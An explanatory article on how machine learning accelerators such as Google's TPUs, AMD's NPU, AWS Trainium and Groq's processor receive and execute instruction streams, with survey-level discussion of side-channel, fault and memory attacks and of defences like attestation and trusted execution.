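# Machine learning accelerators: how their instruction streams work and what these mean for security

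## How an accelerator gets its instructions, and who can see them

A machine learning accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. It works alongside a general-purpose computer, the host, which prepares the work and sends it over. Linux kernel documentation describes three kinds: small circuits at the "edge", for instance inside a laptop's camera; data-centre devices for inference (running a finished model); and data-centre devices for training (producing the model), which have more computing power and faster memory. Graphics processors, or GPUs, were originally made to draw pictures but now do much of the same work.

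An accelerator's instruction stream is the ordered sequence of instructions that the chip, or one unit inside it, executes. A compiler usually writes most of the stream before the model runs, and software on the host delivers it. The stream therefore takes several forms and sits in several memories before the chip executes it, and somebody might read, change or check it at each of those points.

### Why the work is mostly multiplication

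A typical neural network layer multiplies a table of numbers X, the previous layer's output, by a second table W, the weights learned in training. It then applies a simple function f to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, Y = f(XW). If X has b rows and n columns, and W has n rows and m columns, the product takes b × n × m multiplications and about as many additions, while f is applied to only b × m numbers. For square tables, this is roughly n³ operations on n² numbers. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this ratio as the reason Google's accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), are so powerful. The chip uses each number many times after fetching it, so the arithmetic circuits need not sit idle waiting for memory.

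*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured how arithmetic and running time were divided among operations when training one layer of BERT, an early language model, on Nvidia GPUs. Matrix multiplication made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Normalisation steps, which rescale numbers to a common range, took 25.5% of the time for 0.17% of the arithmetic, because they do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch. The exact shares come from an older model and GPU, but chip designers still face the same problem of providing a great many multipliers and keeping them supplied with data.

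The multipliers are in the matrix unit, a block of multiply-and-add circuits that performs matrix multiplication. In recent TPUs, it is a grid of 256 by 256 of these circuits, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. A vector engine next to it applies one operation to many numbers at once. The vector engine runs softmax, which turns a row of scores into proportions that add up to one.

An ordinary processor devotes a lot of its silicon to handling programs whose behavior is hard to predict. Branch prediction guesses which way a program will go at an "if". Caches keep recently used data nearby in case the program needs it again. Out-of-order execution rearranges instructions while the program runs, so that a slow one does not delay the rest. Matrix multiplication has little need for these mechanisms, because its loops run a known number of times over known addresses.

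Google's engineers left all three out of the first TPU, which went into data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that such features speed up the average request but not the slowest one in a hundred. The developers of one Google application had set a 7-millisecond limit for that slowest request. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip, compared with 37% for data buffers and 30% for computation.

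Three things replaced the missing hardware. First, instructions became coarse. The chip had about a dozen, and a single one could start a whole matrix multiplication. Second, most on-chip memory became scratchpad, which means the program specifies which block of numbers to copy in and where to put it, whereas the hardware handles this for a cache. Third, the compiler fixed a static schedule, which is an order of operations (with exact timing on some chips) set before the program runs. A simple schedule might copy in the next block of weights while the matrix unit is still working on the current one. Later TPUs have just as little control hardware relative to arithmetic hardware. How To Scale Your Model describes a design in which one small control core fetches the instructions for 2,048 vector arithmetic units and four matrix units. This saves a lot of hardware but makes the chip poorly suited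 to any work whose steps depend on the data.

### From model code to electrical activity

*How to Profile TPU Programs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, follows a very small piece of a layer through Google's software. The programmer writes one line in JAX, a Python library for numerical work, to multiply a 128×256 table by a 256×16 table, which takes 524,288 multiplications.

The compiler first turns the line into a graph, which lists the operations and the data that flows between them. The four entries in this graph are the two inputs, a conversion of one input to a wider number format, and the multiplication. Each entry includes its shape and number format in readable text. Anyone who has the graph of a full model can therefore read its architecture, but not its weights if they are supplied separately as inputs, as both tables are here.

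The compiler then merges operations where it can and rewrites the graph as a low-level program, which schedules copies between memories and feeds data into the matrix unit. It then translates this program into machine code. A compiled program that runs on the accelerator, such as this one multiplication, is called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). On a TPU, the machine code consists of very long instruction word (VLIW) bundles. Each bundle holds separate operations for several units, and these operations all start together. Toulme, in *from jax to vliw tracing a computation*, rented a TPU and traced two multiplications, with a normalisation and a softmax between them, through these steps for under a dollar. So a paying customer can inspect a good deal of what the compiler does to their own model.

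The driver, the software through which a computer operates a device, then delivers the instructions to the accelerator. The first TPU's driver had two parts. The larger part, according to Jouppi and colleagues, ran as ordinary user software. It translated a model into TPU instructions the first time someone used it, kept the result for later runs, and wrote the weights into the accelerator's memory. The smaller part ran in the operating system kernel and handled only memory and interrupts. The instructions crossed PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its cards. The host server sent them rather than having the TPU fetch them, which made the hardware simpler to design and debug.

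AMD's accelerator for laptops works differently. Santan (2024), in *AMD NPU*, documents the steps:

- The compiler produces two files. One configures a grid of small processors and contains their programs, and the other is a control program that directs them.
- The user's software opens a session with the driver, which finds a free portion of the grid. Firmware on the accelerator's microcontroller sets that portion up.
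- The user's software copies the control program into a 64 MB instruction buffer, which lies in the host's own memory.
- It then submits a command. In general a command is a message from the host that tells the accelerator to copy data, start a program or synchronise. Here it holds pointers to the input, the output and the instruction buffer.
- The driver passes the command to the microcontroller, which executes the control program and signals the host when it reaches the end.

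The command in this design points to data in memory that specifies nearly all of the computation. Anyone who can rewrite that data can change what the accelerator does without changing the command.

While the control program runs, the accelerator moves data by direct memory access (DMA), which means it reads and writes the host's memory without the main processor copying anything. The Linux kernel documentation's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* describes three addresses for the same buffer. The program uses virtual address X, which corresponds to physical address Y. The driver gives the device a third address, Z, which hardware called the IOMMU translates to Y. The IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a device may reach, because the device can't reach memory through an address that has no translation. Some simple systems have no IOMMU and let the device use Y directly, so no translation step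 can stop a wrong address from reaching someone else's data. AMD's chip also attaches an identifier to each portion of the grid, so that several programs can use the accelerator at once, each confined to its own buffers.

The last form of the instruction stream is electrical. When circuits switch, they draw current and emit electromagnetic radiation in amounts that depend on the operation and the numbers involved. An observer can no longer read the instructions directly at this point, but might infer them from measurements of the current or radiation.

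### Observing, checking and altering

Observing a chip while it runs, checking it and altering it are separate abilities, and a person often has some but not others. For example, a customer may be able to verify a chip's firmware while learning nothing about the other models on it, and a saboteur can spoil a computation without reading any of it.

Observing an accelerator mostly means using side channels, which are information that a computation gives off unintentionally, for example through its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an attack on networks that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The number of zeros depends on the input, so the running time does too. The attackers used the running time to predict the network's classifications.

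Recovering the weights is much harder. Many arithmetic units work at the same moment, so a power measurement shows a mixture of all of them, according to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on dedicated inference chips and defences for them. There is also far more to recover than the 128 or 256 bits of a cryptographic key. Many attackers therefore settle for the architecture (the number of layers and their sizes), which can be valuable enough.

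The basic tool for checking a chip is attestation, a statement signed by the chip about its identity and the firmware or software loaded on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document published in 2023 by the internet standards body IETF, divides the job between an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that appraises it and a relying party that acts on the result. In one of its examples, a bank's system refuses to do business with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. Attestation does not test the chip's arithmetic, so a chip with a faulty multiplier could pass and still return wrong answers.

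Alteration can happen in memory or in the running circuits. Lee and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers disturbed about 0.1% of an accelerator's clock cycles and significantly degraded the network's accuracy, without knowing anything about the model. Random errors in the weights usually do less damage, since neural networks tolerate a fair amount of noise, but researchers with full knowledge of a model needed to flip only 10 to 20 well-chosen bits to reduce it to random guessing. Such damage lasts on an inference chip because the chip keeps reusing the same stored weights. Training constantly rewrites the weights, so it can often recover.

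A trusted execution environment is hardware protection meant to prevent code and data from being read or altered, even by the machine's administrator. In one common form, the chip encrypts each block of data before writing it to external memory and stores a cryptographic hash with it. The hash is computed from the block and a counter of how many times the block has changed. If a bit is flipped, the block no longer matches its hash, and the counter lets the chip detect an old block that an attacker has put back.

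### Five vantage points

What a person can do depends on where they stand. The table assumes a machine without a trusted execution environment.

| Vantage point | Can observe | Can check | Can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another program on the same machine | Delays from sharing hardware; sometimes power readings through software | Its own results | Its own job; on vulnerable memory, bits next to data it accesses repeatedly |
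| The machine's administrator | Commands, buffers and programs in host memory | Which driver, firmware and job the machine ran | All of these before the accelerator uses them |
| Someone with a probe | Traffic to external memory, power draw, emissions | Measured behaviour against expected behaviour | External memory, clock and supply voltage |
| A remote customer | Answers and response times; the compiled program, if it is the customer's own | Attestation, or answers against a second computation | Inputs, and any program the customer supplies |
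| An outside inspector | Whatever the operator hands over or allows the inspector to measure | Attestation, records, repeated computations | Normally nothing |

The administrator can see far more than anyone else. As Lee and colleagues note, anyone with full control of the host may be able to access the data it sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself, and an intruder who takes over the operating system gains the same access. This is the main reason for trusted execution environments on accelerators.

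Another program on the same machine can initially see much less, since memory isolation should stop it from reading its neighbour's buffers. But memory isolation does not hide timing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on a shared GPU in which the attacker recovered the layer structure of a neighbour's model from delays that arose when the GPU switched between their jobs. Some systems also provide power readings through a software interface, so measuring power does not always require physical access.

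How easily an attacker can probe an accelerator's memory depends largely on packaging. When the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, there is no exposed bus to tap, and some designers of protected GPUs treat such memory as trustworthy. Many accelerators still use separate memory chips, which an attacker can tap. An attacker can even chill these chips and remove them to read the data they still hold.

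The customer and the inspector are in a weaker position because they may distrust the operator, who runs the machine. Records that the operator supplies are about as trustworthy as the operator. A signature made with a key inside the chip is more trustworthy, provided the operator cannot access the key.

### What a regular stream gives away

A regular instruction stream is easier to predict, which helps those trying to observe it, protect it or check it. The predictions can be very accurate. How To Scale Your Model uses a short calculation, based on the sizes of two tables and the speed of eight TPU cores, to predict that a large multiplication will take 95.6 milliseconds, and the measured time is 96. Jouppi and colleagues built a performance model of the first TPU whose cycle counts differed from the hardware counters by 8% on average across six production applications.

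Somebody checking a machine could use the predicted running time to notice a job that ran far too long or finished far too soon. An observer can also work backwards when arithmetic is the bottleneck, using a layer's running time and the chip's speed to calculate the total number of multiplications, though not the separate dimensions that produced it.

Lee and colleagues explain that dedicated accelerators generally have no conditional branches in their instructions and can complete each operation in a fixed number of cycles, so timing reveals only coarse totals such as the cycles per layer. Traffic to external memory still reveals a lot. Each layer writes its output and the next layer reads it back, so the first read from freshly written addresses marks the boundary between layers, and the size of the region gives the size of the data. Encrypting the data does not prevent this, because the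 addresses stay visible. Oblivious RAM hides the access pattern completely but makes memory much slower. Faster methods add dummy requests or blur the boundaries between layers, but they often lack proof that they work.

Mohammadi and colleagues seem to disagree about the regularity. They call deep learning workloads dynamic and irregular, and argue that varying input sizes, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling add noise that makes attacks harder. Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey covers. The Mohammadi survey includes ordinary processors and GPUs, where the hardware makes many decisions at run time, while Lee and colleagues cover only dedicated inference chips.

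On those dedicated chips, regular memory access also reduces the overhead of memory protection. Maintaining the counters that protection requires is a major source of overhead in ordinary processors. A known access pattern simplifies this work, so most of the remaining overhead comes from encryption and hashing.

A saboteur can even exploit the regularity of an accelerator's traffic. Lee and colleagues describe hardware trojans, malicious circuits inserted into a chip during design or manufacture, that stay dormant until the accelerator accesses the same address many times. Normal traffic cycles through different addresses, so ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger the trojan. For the same reason, the repeated accesses would stand out to anyone recording the addresses.

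## Google's data centre TPU: from a dozen instructions to long bundles

In 2013 Google projected that if people searched by voice for three minutes a day, its data centres would need twice as much computing power. Providing it with ordinary processors would have been very expensive. Jouppi and colleagues recount that Google's engineers instead designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. To save time, they made it a card that plugged into existing servers, with a buffer on the chip for instructions from the host.

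The first TPU could only run trained models. The second, which went into service in 2017, could also train them, and it fetched VLIW bundles from its own memory. Google has used this design in every training TPU since, with wider bundles and more arithmetic circuits.

### The first TPU's instructions

Data in the first TPU travels round a short loop. A 24 MiB scratchpad called the Unified Buffer holds a layer's inputs. The matrix unit multiplies them by weights from Weight Memory, which is 8 GiB of separate memory chips on the card. A bank of accumulators adds up the products. An activation unit then applies the layer's simple function and returns the output to the Unified Buffer, ready for the next layer. Five instructions do most of the work:

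| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read_Host_Memory | Copies inputs from the host's memory into the Unified Buffer |
| Read_Weights | Fetches weights from Weight Memory into a queue in front of the matrix unit |
| MatrixMultiply/Convolve | Multiplies B rows of 256 inputs by a 256×256 block of weights and puts B rows of 256 results in the accumulators |
| Activate | Applies the function to the accumulated results and writes them to the Unified Buffer |
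| Write_Host_Memory | Copies results from the Unified Buffer to the host's memory |

The remaining instructions handle chores such as changing settings, synchronising, interrupting the host and halting.

The MatrixMultiply instruction is 12 bytes long. Three bytes give the address of the inputs in the Unified Buffer, two give the accumulator address for the results, and four give the length B. The last three hold the code that identifies the instruction and some flags. No field gives the address of the weights. The matrix unit takes them from the queue that Read_Weights fills, so the result depends on the order of the instructions as well as their contents.

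Each instruction does a lot of work because the host sends instructions over PCIe, which is slow compared with the chip. With B set to 200, the 12-byte instruction starts 13 million multiply-and-add operations. An instruction can also carry a repeat count, so the host doesn't have to send it again.

The chip has no branch instructions and no program counter, the register that an ordinary processor uses to keep its place in a program. It therefore can't skip or repeat a step based on a result it has just computed, and the host makes any such decision. Instructions start in the order they arrive.

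The instructions can still overlap, because the chip has separate hardware for copying data to and from the host, fetching weights, multiplying and applying activation functions. While the matrix unit works on one block, the chip can fetch the next block of weights and apply the activation function to earlier results. Read_Weights counts as finished once it has sent its address to memory, so later instructions can start before the weights arrive. If the weights or inputs have not arrived when a multiplication is due, the matrix unit waits.

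The matrix unit also has to wait at the boundary between layers, since one layer's output is the next layer's input. The program marks that point with an explicit synchronisation instruction. Without it, the matrix unit could read the Unified Buffer before the activation unit had finished writing there.

### A multiplication in a systolic array

Reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the matrix unit reads each input once and passes it from one multiplier to the next. Engineers call this grid of multipliers a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood from the heart.

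For example, suppose a 2×2 array multiplies inputs X, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by weights W, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each of the four cells holds one weight, which stays in place. In every cycle, a cell multiplies the input from its left by its weight, adds the running sum from above, and passes the input to the right and the new sum down. The inputs 1 and 3 enter the top row from the left. The inputs 2 and 4 enter the bottom row one cycle later, so that they arrive together with the right sums.

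| Cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The finished numbers leave through the bottom row and form the product XW, whose rows are (19, 22) and (43, 50). The work crosses the grid as a diagonal wave. No cell looks up an address or decodes an instruction. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on the history of the TPU, Jouppi (2025) says that the array replaces complex control logic with a single "enable" bit that travels with the data. The array also uses each number more than 100 times each time the chip fetches it.

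The first TPU's array is 256 cells wide and 256 deep. Once the wave has crossed it, a row of 256 results comes out every cycle, so B rows take B cycles. A new block of weights takes 256 cycles to shift in from the top. The matrix unit has room for a second block, so it can shift in the next weights while multiplying by the current ones.

### Timing one layer

These figures are enough to predict how long a layer takes. Suppose a layer has 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and 8-bit weights, and the chip processes a batch of 200 examples together. The weight table is 1,024 by 1,024, so it must be cut into 4 × 4 = 16 tiles to fit the array. Each tile needs 200 cycles, one per example:

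16 × 200 = 3,200 cycles, and 3,200 ÷ 700 million cycles per second ≈ 4.6 microseconds.

But the weights must first arrive. They occupy 1 MiB, and the first TPU's Weight Memory delivers 34 GB per second:

1,048,576 bytes ÷ 34 billion bytes per second ≈ 31 microseconds.

Fetching a tile takes about 1,350 chip cycles, almost seven times as long as the 200 cycles of arithmetic that use it. Because the two overlap, the layer's total time depends on the fetches and is about 16 times 1,350 cycles. It would be the same for any batch of up to about 1,350 examples.

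Measurements by Jouppi and colleagues fit this arithmetic well. One of the production networks they studied, MLP0, has five layers of this type and ran with a batch of 200. In every 1,350 cycles, the array should spend 200 multiplying (15%), 256 shifting weights in (19%) and the rest waiting for weights (66%). According to the chip's counters, 17.5% of all cycles were lost to other causes, such as waiting for inputs from the host. Of the remaining cycles, 15% were spent multiplying, 19% shifting and 65% waiting for weights.

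None of the terms in the calculation depends on the values of the inputs or weights. The array spends a cycle multiplying by zero, as it does for any other number, because the designers had no time to add support for skipping zeros. An attacker therefore could not infer a network's classifications from the time saved on zeros. Speed does depend on the number format. The array runs at half speed if either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits, and at quarter speed if both do.

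Someone who timed the layer could work out how many tiles it uses, but not its exact dimensions. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that a 600×600 weight table from another production network takes nine tiles and 18 microseconds. The tiles along two of its edges are partly empty, but they take as long as full ones. A 700×700 or 256×2,304 table would also need nine tiles, so it would take the same time.

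A remote customer would see this less clearly, because communication between the host and the TPU took 11% to 76% as long as the TPU's own work, depending on the application, and the host also had to run its own part of the program.

### Why training needed a programmable chip

According to Jouppi, by late 2014 Google's ability to train models had become the limit on how many it could produce, but people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build. Training runs each layer forwards and then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. The chip has to store intermediate results for the backward pass and use a number format with a wider range than 8-bit integers. It also has to support the new methods that researchers keep inventing.

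The first TPU's loop was too rigid for this. Its activation unit had a fixed set of functions built into the silicon, and researchers who wanted a different one had to compute it elsewhere. In *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, Norrie, Patil and colleagues present the second TPU as a series of changes to the first. The designers merged the separate buffers for activations and accumulated sums into one vector memory, a general-purpose scratchpad controlled by the program. They replaced the activation unit with a general-purpose vector engine and attached the matrix unit to it as a coprocessor. They also connected external memory to the vector memory instead of directly to the matrix unit, and added links to other TPUs.

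Early in 2015, while Google was designing the chip, researchers published batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread across a batch. It sped up training so much that Google had to support it. The designers could break it down into vector additions and multiplications plus one inverse square root, but it needed so many vector operations that they made the vector engine eight times wider.

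The team was less inventive about control. Jouppi summarised the plan as "Don't invent anything more than necessary". They started from a standard vector processor, a design that dates back to the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1975, and added matrix operations. They chose VLIW, in which the compiler works out in advance which operations can run together, so the chip needs no circuits to find them. They chose it because compilers could already schedule several operations per cycle using techniques from scientific computing.

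### The 322-bit bundle

Each core of the second and third TPUs executes bundles of 322 bits. Norrie and colleagues list the contents:

| Part of the bundle | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar slots | 2 | Arithmetic on single numbers, such as addresses and loop counts |
| Vector arithmetic slots | 2 | One operation each on a whole vector register |
| Vector load and store slots | 2 | Copying between vector memory and registers |
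| Matrix push slot | 1 | Sending data to the matrix unit |
| Matrix pop slot | 1 | Collecting results from the matrix unit |
| Miscellaneous slot | 1 | Other operations |
| Immediates | 6 | Constants that the operations use |

The scalar unit controls the core. It fetches a complete bundle from an on-chip instruction memory, decodes it and executes the scalar slots itself. It then forwards the other operations, with any scalar values they need, to the vector engine and matrix unit, which execute them slightly later. Because the instruction memory is not a cache, the compiler must schedule copying the next part of any program that is too long to fit, just as it does for data.

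The vector engine has 128 lanes, and each lane handles eight numbers at once. Each of the 32 vector registers therefore holds a table of 8 by 128 numbers of 32 bits each, or 4 KiB, and a single operation acts on all 1,024 numbers. Each core has 16 MiB of vector memory, divided among the lanes, and each lane loads from and stores to its own slice only. This keeps the wiring short, but some steps have to combine numbers from different lanes, such as softmax, which needs the sum of a whole row of scores. For these steps, the core has another unit that transposes tables, adds up rows and shuffles numbers between lanes.

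The matrix unit no longer has an instruction that runs for thousands of cycles. The program pushes data from the vector engine into a queue, the systolic array processes it, and the program later pops the results. The array is 128×128, smaller than the first TPU's. Small layers leave much of a large array empty. Norrie and colleagues found that four 128×128 arrays kept 1.6 times as many multipliers busy as one 256×256 array, which has the same total number.

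A well-scheduled loop keeps most of the slots full. In one bundle, the core might load the twelfth block of inputs, push the eleventh into the matrix unit, pop the results for the fifth, replace the negative numbers in the fourth with zeros and store the third, while the scalar slots update an address and decrement the loop counter. Each block takes many cycles to go through these steps, but a new one can enter as soon as there is room.

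This works because the compiler knows how long each operation in the core takes, but it can't know exactly when data will arrive from external memory. DMA hardware copies this data in the background, and the core tracks the copies with synchronisation flags. The program starts a copy, carries on with other work and, when it needs the data, stalls until the flag shows that the copy is complete. Copies to another TPU work the same way. A program can write to another chip's memory but not read from it. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), the hardware leaves safety and synchronisation to software.

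The second TPU also had much faster external memory, which changes the layer-timing example. With 16-bit weights, the 1,024×1,024 layer occupies 2 MiB and arrives in 3 microseconds at 700 GB per second. The multiplications and additions for a batch of 200 take about 9 microseconds at the chip's peak of 46 trillion operations per second. Arithmetic is now the bottleneck, so doubling the batch would roughly double the time. The time still depends on the shape of the work, but an observer could now also use it to learn something about the batch size.

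### From Ironwood to the eighth generation

Google has changed this design little. Jouppi and colleagues report in a 2026 article that the second TPU's block diagram still applies to Ironwood, the seventh generation. Google widens the bundle whenever it adds hardware to control, and Ironwood's bundle is more than 50% wider than the original 322 bits. Programs compiled for one generation don't run on the next. Intel could hardly break compatibility with old PC software this way, but Google can recompile its models.

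The vector engine has grown from two restricted arithmetic units per lane to four general-purpose ones. Jouppi and colleagues say that Ironwood's registers have also doubled in both dimensions, to 16 by 256. *FlyWheel* (2026), which presents fast attention programs for the sixth and seventh generations, still gives 8 by 128 for TPU registers. (Attention is the step in which a language model compares each word with others.)

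Attention shows why Google keeps strengthening the vector engine. It consists of one matrix multiplication, a softmax and a second matrix multiplication. The softmax is vector work, which TPUs do much more slowly than matrix multiplication, so a faster matrix unit barely helps if the softmax takes longest. The compiler has to find vector work to place alongside matrix work in the same bundle. *CLiS* (2026), a study of attention in video models, examined compiled Ironwood bundles and found where the two kinds of work overlapped and where the matrix unit had to wait. It used a readable low-level form of the program that the compiler produces, along with the compiler's estimate of the cycles each bundle would take.

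Training TPUs also contain small separate processors called SparseCores, which take up about 5% of the chip. They look up entries in embedding tables, which store a list of learned numbers for each item, such as a video or a product. The number of items varies between requests, and the time a SparseCore instruction takes depends on the data.

Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026: TPU 8t, mainly for training, and TPU 8i, mainly for serving finished models. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that 8t has a better-balanced vector engine, so more of the softmax and normalisation work can overlap with matrix multiplication. It also supports 4-bit numbers, which double the matrix unit's speed. TPU 8i has 384 MB of vector memory, three times as much as 8t. It replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with an engine that combines results from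 different cores.

Gupta and Mugazambi don't describe the instruction format. It has probably not changed much, judging by ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Google's presentation at a chip conference. The block diagram of 8t looks very similar to earlier ones, and Google still designs the compiler and hardware together to leave the chip as few decisions as possible at run time. In November 2026 Google added two more systems, TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists all four as "coming soon", so Ironwood is the newest generally available TPU.

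### Security consequences

When an ordinary processor guesses wrongly at a branch, it discards the results of the instructions it ran on that guess, but traces remain in its caches, and attackers have used such traces to read secrets. The first TPU has no caches or branch prediction and doesn't switch between threads from different programs, so it can't leave these traces, although its host, an ordinary processor, still can.

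In later TPUs, the scalar unit can branch, so constant timing depends on the program as well as the hardware. In ordinary layers, every size is known at compile time and there is little need to branch on the data. SparseCores are the clearest exception. For example, if a recommendation system looks up everything a person has watched, its running time could reveal something about the length of that person's viewing history.

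The regular schedule also produces a recognisable pattern. Weights arrive in equal tiles, the matrix unit pauses at layer boundaries, and attention alternates between matrix and vector work. Average power is a poor way to observe this pattern, at least on the first TPU. Jouppi and colleagues found that at 10% load the chip drew 88% of its full-load power, because the short development schedule had left no time for many energy-saving features. Finer measurements can reveal much more. Researchers recovered a model from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's small Edge TPU. TPU 8t overlaps vector and matrix work more closely, which might make the boundaries between steps harder to detect, though Google introduced the change for speed.

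Because the hardware is simple, much depends on the compiler. If the compiler leaves out a wait, the core can read old data from a valid address, and the program may continue without reporting an error.

Ironwood checks its own arithmetic for errors caused by faulty circuits. A replay unit picks vector bundles at random and uses idle slots to repeat some of their operations on different lanes. If the answers differ, a circuit is faulty. This adds no running time, and Jouppi and colleagues report that it has found defective chips that every other test had missed. But if the compiler has written the wrong operation, both lanes will compute the same wrong answer, so replay is unlikely to catch a compiler fault like the one that affected TPUs in 2025.

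The chip's security also depends on whoever supplies the program. On the first TPU this was the host, which could change any instruction until it sent it. Weight Memory could hold many models at once, and the driver presumably had to keep them apart. Later TPUs fetch their own bundles, but the host still starts the work. A bad program can also reach further now, because a TPU can write directly into the memory of other chips. In a full Ironwood system, 9,216 chips share 1.77 petabytes of memory in this way.

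TPU 8t can now exchange data directly with network cards and storage, without passing it through the host's processor or memory. Google did this to remove a bottleneck, but an inspector who relied on records of host memory would miss those transfers.

Google designed TPU 8tx for customers who want to run models on sensitive data. It combines 8t chips with AMD host processors, whereas 8t and 8i use Google's own Axion processors as hosts. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google probably chose AMD because Google's audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86 processors, such as AMD's.

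Physical access to TPUs is changing too. An attacker with a probe might have tapped the first TPU's separate memory chips, but later generations have their memory in the same package as the processor. For most of the TPU's history, the attacker would also have had to get into one of Google's buildings. But Vahdat (2026) says in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres, where they or their staff can open the machines.

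## AWS Trainium and the Groq processor: separate queues and exact timing

A TPU core has one main instruction stream, and each VLIW bundle in it starts work on several units at once. The Trainium accelerators from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the processor from the start-up Groq instead give each unit its own stream, so the units must be synchronized. On Trainium, a unit waits for a signal that its data is ready. On Groq's chip, the compiler calculates the cycle in which the data will arrive, and the unit starts in that cycle without checking.

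### Trainium's engines

AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* explains the hardware to people who write kernels in NKI, Amazon's programming language for these chips. The first Trainium has two cores, each with four engines:

| Engine | Work | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Matrix multiplication in a 128×128 systolic array | 2.8 GHz |
| Vector | Operations in which each result depends on several inputs, such as finding the largest number in a row | 1.12 GHz |
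| Scalar | Functions in which each result depends on one input, such as exponentials | 1.4 GHz |
| GpSimd | Anything else, on eight small processors that can run any C or C++ program | 1.4 GHz |

Despite its name, the scalar engine processes 128 numbers per cycle, just as the vector engine does.

Each engine has a sequencer that fetches, decodes and issues its instructions. The sequencer can also calculate addresses, branch and start DMA transfers. A fifth sequencer, the Sync Engine, handles only this control work. Programs mostly use it to start DMA transfers so the other engines can keep running their own instructions.

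The engines share two scratchpads. The larger holds 24 MiB of inputs and results, and the smaller is a 2 MiB partial-sum buffer where the tensor engine writes its output.

Since the four streams run at their own pace, one engine could read data before another had finished writing it. Hardware semaphores prevent this. A semaphore is a small counter that one engine changes when it completes a step, while another waits for it to reach the required value. Programmers don't have to write these waits into NKI kernels, because the compiler works out which instructions depend on each other and inserts the waits.

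On Trainium, a matrix multiplication takes two instructions. LoadStationary copies a matrix of up to 128 by 128 numbers into the systolic array, and MultiplyMoving passes up to 512 columns of a second matrix through it. As on the first TPU, the array can load its next matrix while it multiplies with the current one.

### A softmax across three engines

Suppose an attention layer compares 128 words with 512 others, each represented by 128 numbers. The tensor engine produces a 128-by-512 table of scores, which exactly fills one of the eight banks in the partial-sum buffer. The softmax then subtracts each row's largest score from every score in that row, so that the exponentials don't overflow. It takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials.

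AWS's rule of thumb for these instructions is about one cycle per column. The times below follow from that rule and leave out fixed overheads:

| Engine | Step | Waits for | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Multiplies to get the scores | DMA transfers of both inputs | 0.18 microseconds |
| Vector | Finds the largest score in each row | The tensor engine's scores | 0.46 microseconds |
| Scalar | Subtracts it, takes exponentials and adds up each row | The vector engine's largest scores | 0.37 microseconds |
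| Vector | Divides each row by its total | The scalar engine's totals | 0.46 microseconds |

The whole chain takes about 1.5 microseconds, and the tensor engine is busy with it for only an eighth of that time. It can use the rest to work on the next block of scores, which it writes to another bank.

The vector and scalar engines can't overlap as freely, because they can't access the partial-sum buffer at the same time. While the scalar engine takes exponentials of the first block's scores in the buffer, the vector engine can't search the second block's scores. Neither step depends on the other's result, but the compiler still has to schedule them one after the other. The two steps together occupy the buffer for 0.82 microseconds per block, more than four times as long as the multiplication.

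The tensor engine may also be busy with work that isn't part of the model's arithmetic. For example, the second multiplication in attention needs the softmax results transposed, which the tensor engine can do by multiplying them by an identity matrix. An estimate of a model's size based on how busy the engine is would include these multiplications too.

Later generations keep the same four engines. According to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, Trainium2 has eight cores instead of two. Its vector engine is two to four times as wide, depending on the number format, which should shorten steps like those in the softmax. AWS describes Trainium3's core layout as similar to earlier versions, with a larger scratchpad of 32 MiB.

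### Groq's assembly line

*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) presented Groq's first chip, the Tensor Streaming Processor. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, had also co-written Google's paper on the first TPU.

A conventional multi-core chip repeats a complete core many times. Groq's processor instead groups the parts of a core by function into columns, so that one column contains only memory, another only arithmetic units, and so on. Each column has 20 tiles, and each tile handles 16 numbers, so a column handles 320 numbers. Data flows sideways across the columns, moving one register further each cycle. Instructions enter at the bottom of a column and move up one tile per cycle. A unit computes when an instruction and its data reach it in the same cycle.

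The Groq processor has 144 independent instruction queues. Abts and colleagues left out caches and arbiters (circuits that decide which of two competing requests goes first) because their behaviour at run time is hard to predict. The control circuits take up less than 3% of the chip, close to the first TPU's 2%.

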